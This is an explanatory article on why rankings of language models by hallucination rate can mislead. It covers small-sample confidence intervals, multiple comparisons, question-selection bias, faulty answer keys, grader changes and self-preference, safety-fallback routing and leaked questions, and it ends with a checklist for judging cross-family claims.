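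They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for percentages. If a model makes no errors on n questions, the Wilson interval for its error rate runs from zero to 3.84 / (n + 3.84). GPT-5.4 had no hallucinations in the 24 pancreatitis answers, so its true rate could be as high as 14%. If GPT-5's perfect faithfulness score in the HKU ranking comes from 25 questions, its true score could be as low as 87%.

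For small tests, Bowyer and colleagues' advice is better than Miller's and takes no more work. But the drop from 95% to 92.5% is much smaller than the drop to 51% that Qiu found for clustered questions, so a tester with limited time should deal with topics first. The Wilson interval doesn't account for clustering. In Bowyer and colleagues' small clustered tests, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave reliable intervals.

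### Ranking many models at once

A table of 37 models contains 666 pairs. If all the models were equally good and a reader tested every pair at the 5% level, about 33 pairs would appear to differ.

The top and bottom places are especially misleading. Suppose 37 identical models each have an 80% chance of getting any question right, and they answer 25 questions independently. The best would typically get 24 right (96%) and the worst 15 or 16 (about 60%). Faithfulness scores in the HKU ranking ran from 56 to 100, a somewhat wider range than chance alone would produce, so some of the differences are real, but chance could easily explain the order of neighbouring models.

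The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The five models in the pancreatitis study make ten pairs, so a difference between two models needs a p-value below 0.5%. DeepSeek hallucinated on nine questions and GPT-5.4 on none. If each failure were equally likely to come from either model, all nine would come from the same model with a probability of 2 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.4%, so this difference just passes. Qwen's five failures against GPT-5.4's none give about 6%, which wouldn't pass even without the correction.

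For 666 pairs, the threshold would be 0.0075%, and a test would need far more questions to detect a difference. A buyer can avoid most of this increase by choosing two or three candidates before looking at the scores and comparing only those, question by question, on the topics they care about. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, handles the pairing, clustering and correction for multiple comparisons.

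## How do question writers, graders and settings tilt the ranking?

Adding questions to a test reduces random error, but it can't correct a wrong answer key, a biased grader or a setting that suits one vendor. Most of these problems seem to change scores by only a few points each, so they matter mainly when models have similar scores. The main exception is web search, which can raise accuracy by about 20 points.

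### Questions chosen because a model failed them

Ortiz writes in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that OpenAI accepted a question for the original SimpleQA only if it made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. This is an easy way to make a test hard, but it selects questions that expose gaps in OpenAI's own models. Later OpenAI models may share some of those gaps if they learned from similar data.

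Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 questions and keeps only the 400 that vendor A's old model got wrong. Vendors A and B then release new models with equal amounts of knowledge, but A's new model still has many of the old one's gaps.

| Correct answers | A's new model | B's new model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 questions | 700 | 700 |
| The 600 that A's old model got right | 580 | 470 |
| The 400 that A's old model got wrong | 120 | 230 |
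| Score on the 400 kept questions | 30% | 57.5% |

B leads by 27.5 points on the published test, although the models are equal on the full set. If the tester collected ten times as many questions in the same way, B's lead would stay the same and look more certain.

The effect on SimpleQA was probably much smaller than this. A question qualified even if only the much weaker GPT-3.5 got it wrong, so many questions that GPT-4o could answer stayed in. In OpenAI's original results, GPT-4o got about 38% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 29%, so the selection didn't put OpenAI's model behind Claude. Claude also declined to answer more often, which lowers accuracy. Measuring the bias exactly would require testing the same models on the questions OpenAI rejected.

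When Google's researchers made SimpleQA Verified, they corrected wrong reference answers, removed near-duplicate questions and balanced the topics. But all 1,000 questions came from SimpleQA, so they had passed OpenAI's filter.

Filtering questions against several vendors' models makes it less likely that only one family is put at a disadvantage. Jackson and colleagues tested each AA-Omniscience question on models from many labs and used the results to make sure the final set was hard enough. Such filtering may still disadvantage the models it uses relative to models that were left out or released later.

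Artificial Analysis acknowledges this problem in another test, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The test's creators chose questions by trying them on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three models from OpenAI's o1 series. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis discourages readers from comparing those six models directly with models that were not used in the selection.

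### Wrong answers in the key

OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had a wrong reference answer or some other fault. These faults lower the best models' scores the most, because a model that would have missed the question anyway loses nothing.

If 30 of 1,000 questions had a wrong reference answer, a system that always answers and is right 95% of the time would have about 28 correct answers marked wrong. Its recorded errors would rise from 50 to about 78, so more than a third of its apparent hallucinations would be mistakes in the answer key. A model that knew only 30% of the answers would have about nine correct answers marked wrong.

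The *New York Times* commissioned the startup Oumi to test Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, with SimpleQA's questions. Across 4,326 searches, Oumi found that the summaries were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. Google objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect answers, that Oumi had used one AI model to grade another, and that people don't search for questions like these.

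Google's first objection is a good one against the 91% figure. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, they could account for up to a third of the 9% of answers marked wrong. The objection is much weaker against the six-point improvement, because Oumi used the same benchmark both times. On the last point, Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's argument was "somewhat valid" but that outside evaluations are crucial for avoiding conflicts of interest.

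### When the grader changes

AA-Omniscience has used three language models as graders. The first was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Jackson and colleagues chose because its grades matched human grades better than those of GPT-5 and two open models. Artificial Analysis switched to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026, when Google retired the first model, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026.

The version history in Artificial Analysis' methodology confirms the August change but gives no figure for its effect on scores. The methodology does describe checks of Luna's grades against human judgement on two other tests, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents.

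A small change in grading can move the conditional hallucination rate by more than two points. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort has an accuracy of 58.3% and an error share of 4.8%. If a stricter grader moved one response in 100 from "partial" to "wrong", the error share would rise to 5.8% and the conditional rate would go from 11.4% to about 13.8%. The same change would add only 1.1 points for Command A+, because it misses far more questions. A new grader can therefore change the gap between two models even if it reclassifies the same number of answers for each.

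Recorded rates have moved by several points, but other things changed as well:

- GPT-5.6 Terra's conditional rate was 85% in July and is 89.4% on the current version. Artificial Analysis replaced both the grader and many of the questions in between.
- Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 53% at its November 2025 launch and 56% in Artificial Analysis' results from March 2026. The January grader change falls between those dates, but a new run or corrected questions could also explain the rise.
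- Claude 4.5 Haiku's two launch figures, 28% and 26%, came from the same grader, so a difference of two points doesn't need a new grader to explain it.

Claude 4.1 Opus had a hallucination rate of 48% at launch and 0% in the March 2026 results. The 0% was gone by April, when the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' results was 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20. A failed run or a data error is a more likely explanation for the 0% than a real improvement in the model.

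To isolate the grader's effect, a tester can have both graders mark the same saved answers, since rerunning the models would produce new ones. Artificial Analysis regraded every model on CritPt, a physics test, when its grading improved in November 2026. Publishing old and new grades for the same AA-Omniscience answers would show how much the August change mattered.

### Do graders favour their own family?

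Language models seem to favour their own writing somewhat. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared AI judges with human ones and found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the researchers considered their data too limited to establish a general bias. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* reports that judges rated their own answers roughly 3% higher on average than other models' answers. To reduce this bias, the leaderboard averages the verdicts of judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

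The bias should be weaker on short factual questions than on essays, where a judge may prefer a familiar style. An answer of "28.0" checked against a reference answer of "24.8" has little style to influence the judge. The judge has more freedom in borderline cases, such as deciding whether a hedged reply counts as declining to answer.

AA-Omniscience's results don't show strong favouritism either. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest hallucination rates when a Gemini model was the judge, and none of the three lowest rates belongs to an OpenAI model now that an OpenAI model is the judge. There could still be a bias of two or three points, which would be hard to detect because the differences between models are much larger.

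Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges from different vendors to reduce this bias in some tests of longer work. It still uses a single judge for AA-Omniscience, which is reasonable for short answers but leaves close rankings less certain.

### Vectara's detector

On Vectara's summary test, every hallucination rate depends on one detection model, HHEM, which Vectara also sells. The comparison is fair only if HHEM makes mistakes equally often on every model's summaries. It may not, because a summary that closely copies the source is easier to check than one that rephrases it.

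Suppose one model copies wording from the source and another rephrases it, but each writes unsupported claims in 4% of its summaries. If the detector catches 80% of those summaries, and wrongly flags 2% of the first model's good summaries and 6% of the second's, the published rates will be about 5% and 9%, with the entire gap due to writing style.

In the published results, the detector flagged 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's summaries, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 3.4% of that model's good summaries. But it might make more mistakes on summaries by other models.

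Nguyen and colleagues' distillation experiment provides the best available check of Vectara's detector against another. The two detectors disagreed in three of the six comparisons, so the choice of detector can decide which of two similar models looks better. The gap between 4% and 12% on the Vectara leaderboard is probably too large to come from style alone, but checking a few hundred summaries by hand for each model would be much better evidence.

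### Prompts, search and products

Models in AA-Omniscience are told to answer only if they are confident and reminded that declining is better than being wrong. The hallucination rate therefore depends partly on how well a model follows this instruction. Most models didn't follow it very well at launch. Of the 36 that Jackson and colleagues tested, one attempted 42% of the questions and all the others attempted at least 65%.

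The instruction makes the test fairer, because it tells every model how the scoring works. But ordinary users rarely include one. If one vendor's model is cautious by default and another's is cautious only when asked, the two could tie on this test but behave very differently in daily use. Running the questions with and without the instruction would show how much each model depends on it.

Reasoning effort has a similar effect, moving the conditional rates of Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra by about seven points each. Web search can matter more. Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified correctly without search, while AI Overviews using Gemini 3 reached 91% on the original SimpleQA with it. The questions and graders differed, so the 19-point gap is only a rough estimate of search's effect. If a company reports its own model with search and a competitor's without it, the comparison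 partly measures the effect of search.

Products from the same vendor can also differ. *Can you trust AI?*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, found that Google's AI Overviews and Gemini chatbot performed differently, although both use Gemini models. A score for "Gemini" may therefore not apply to the product a reader uses.

The company hosting a model could also cause a poor score, as Irena Gao and colleagues' study of Llama services suggests. Vendors' built-in document tools can likewise make the same model perform differently, so Artificial Analysis extracts the text itself for its test on long PDF files.

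### When another model answers

A few answers credited to Claude Fable 5.1 may come from a different model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with safeguards that pass certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic now sends blocked biology, chemistry and life sciences requests to Opus 5 and blocked offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also have fallbacks, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

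Classifiers make the decision. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes them as smaller AI systems that detect restricted tasks and harmful outputs. They also check web results, files and memory, so material the user never typed can trigger a switch. Anthropic is also factoring in how much it trusts an account, so two testers might get different results from identical questions.

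Results can also depend on how testers reach the model. In Anthropic's app, the switch to Opus 4.8 is automatic, and a label shows which model answered. Developers who use the programming interface receive a refusal and can choose to retry with Opus, according to WaveSpeedAI, a model-hosting company. For the same question, one tester might therefore record a refusal and another an answer from Opus.

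How the tester counts blocked questions can change the conditional rate by a surprising amount. For example, suppose a model has Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68.4% and conditional rate of 70%, and a classifier blocks a random 3% of the questions. If the tester counts those as declined, accuracy falls by about two points but the conditional rate falls to about 64%. The model would look more cautious, even though it is no better at recognizing its limits.

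Artificial Analysis labels the affected entries "Default Fallback", so readers can at least see that each is a system of models. It also says in its methodology that questions blocked by every available service don't materially lower scores. That is plausible for a test of ordinary professional knowledge, but publishing the number of answers from each fallback model would let readers check. A test on virology or hacking would probably trigger many more switches to fallback models.

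### Answers that change from day to day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. They marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some questions were simple and factual, and others covered civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

Many answers were accurate and reliable, but in a handful of cases they were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer. Chatbots also presented outdated information as current, or a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. The Open Data Institute, which built a separate benchmark on British public services, also reports high levels of inconsistency.

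A model's average score can be stable even when many of its answers are not, so these findings need not conflict with the steady scores that Jackson and colleagues saw over ten runs. Suppose that, on 600 of 6,000 questions, a model is equally likely to be right or wrong each time it answers. Its accuracy would typically vary by only 0.2 points between runs, and its net score by about 0.4. But a user who repeated one of those 600 questions would get a different answer about half the time.

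If a chatbot's answers to two questions in a set of 22 vary by chance, its score can move by nine percentage points. A comparison that asks each chatbot a few questions on one afternoon could have a different winner the next day. Full Fact's daily repeats are a good safeguard against this, but they can't by themselves show why an answer changed. It may have changed because of chance, new search results or an update by the vendor.

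### Leaked questions and vendors' own scores

Once a tester publishes questions with their answers, a vendor may train on them, even by accident. The model would then score higher on those questions without getting better at similar ones. SimpleQA has been public since 2024, and a system with web search might also find its answer key online.

Artificial Analysis compared net scores on the public and private AA-Omniscience questions, which partly tests whether models had trained on the public ones. If many had, scores on the public questions should have been higher, but they averaged 0.2 points lower across the 86 models.

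This is a useful starting point but weak evidence about leaks, because the public questions had only just come out. The average could also hide a leak that helped only one model, since a five-point gain for that model would raise the average by less than 0.1. Repeating the comparison for each new model would be a much better test.

Vendors who test their own models can tilt a comparison without cheating. They choose which benchmarks to publish, how much effort each model gets and which competitors to include. If a company's model and a competitor's were equally good, the company's model would come first on at least one of five independent tests about 97% of the time.

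When Anthropic released Fable 5, it reported higher scores than OpenAI and Google DeepMind on all benchmarks, according to Axios. Leading on every benchmark is better evidence than leading on one selected benchmark, but readers still need to know who chose the benchmarks and who ran the competitors' models. Full Fact argues that AI companies shouldn't evaluate their own models. Outside testers can also have commercial interests. Vectara, for example, sells a hallucination detector.

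Results deserve more trust when they reflect badly on the vendor that published them. OpenAI published the PersonQA scores that made o3 look worse than o1, and Google published the drop in Gemini 3 Pro's score on the grounding part of FACTS. Neither company had an obvious reason to exaggerate those problems.

### A checklist for cross-family claims

Someone who reads that one family hallucinates less than another should check the following:

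- **The fraction.** *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes Gemini 3 Pro's 88% hallucination rate as a share of all answers. The same model got 54% right, so the two would add up to 142%. The 88% is a conditional rate.
- **The exact system.** Look for the version, reasoning effort, search tools, host and any fallback model. Both sides should have the settings that a buyer would use.
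- **The questions.** Find out whose failures the testers used to select them, whether anyone has checked the answer key, and whether the questions were public before the models' training ended.
- **The grader.** Both models need the same grader and grading instructions. If the gap is only a few points, look for a second grader from another vendor or a check by people.
- **The date.** Artificial Analysis revises both its tests and its models' results, so Sebastian Raschka, who republishes its scores, records the date on which he collected them. Scores from different versions don't belong in one ranking.
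- **The sample.** Look for error bars and enough topics, as well as enough questions.
- **The tester.** Ask who paid for the comparison and whether an organisation with different interests has found a similar gap.
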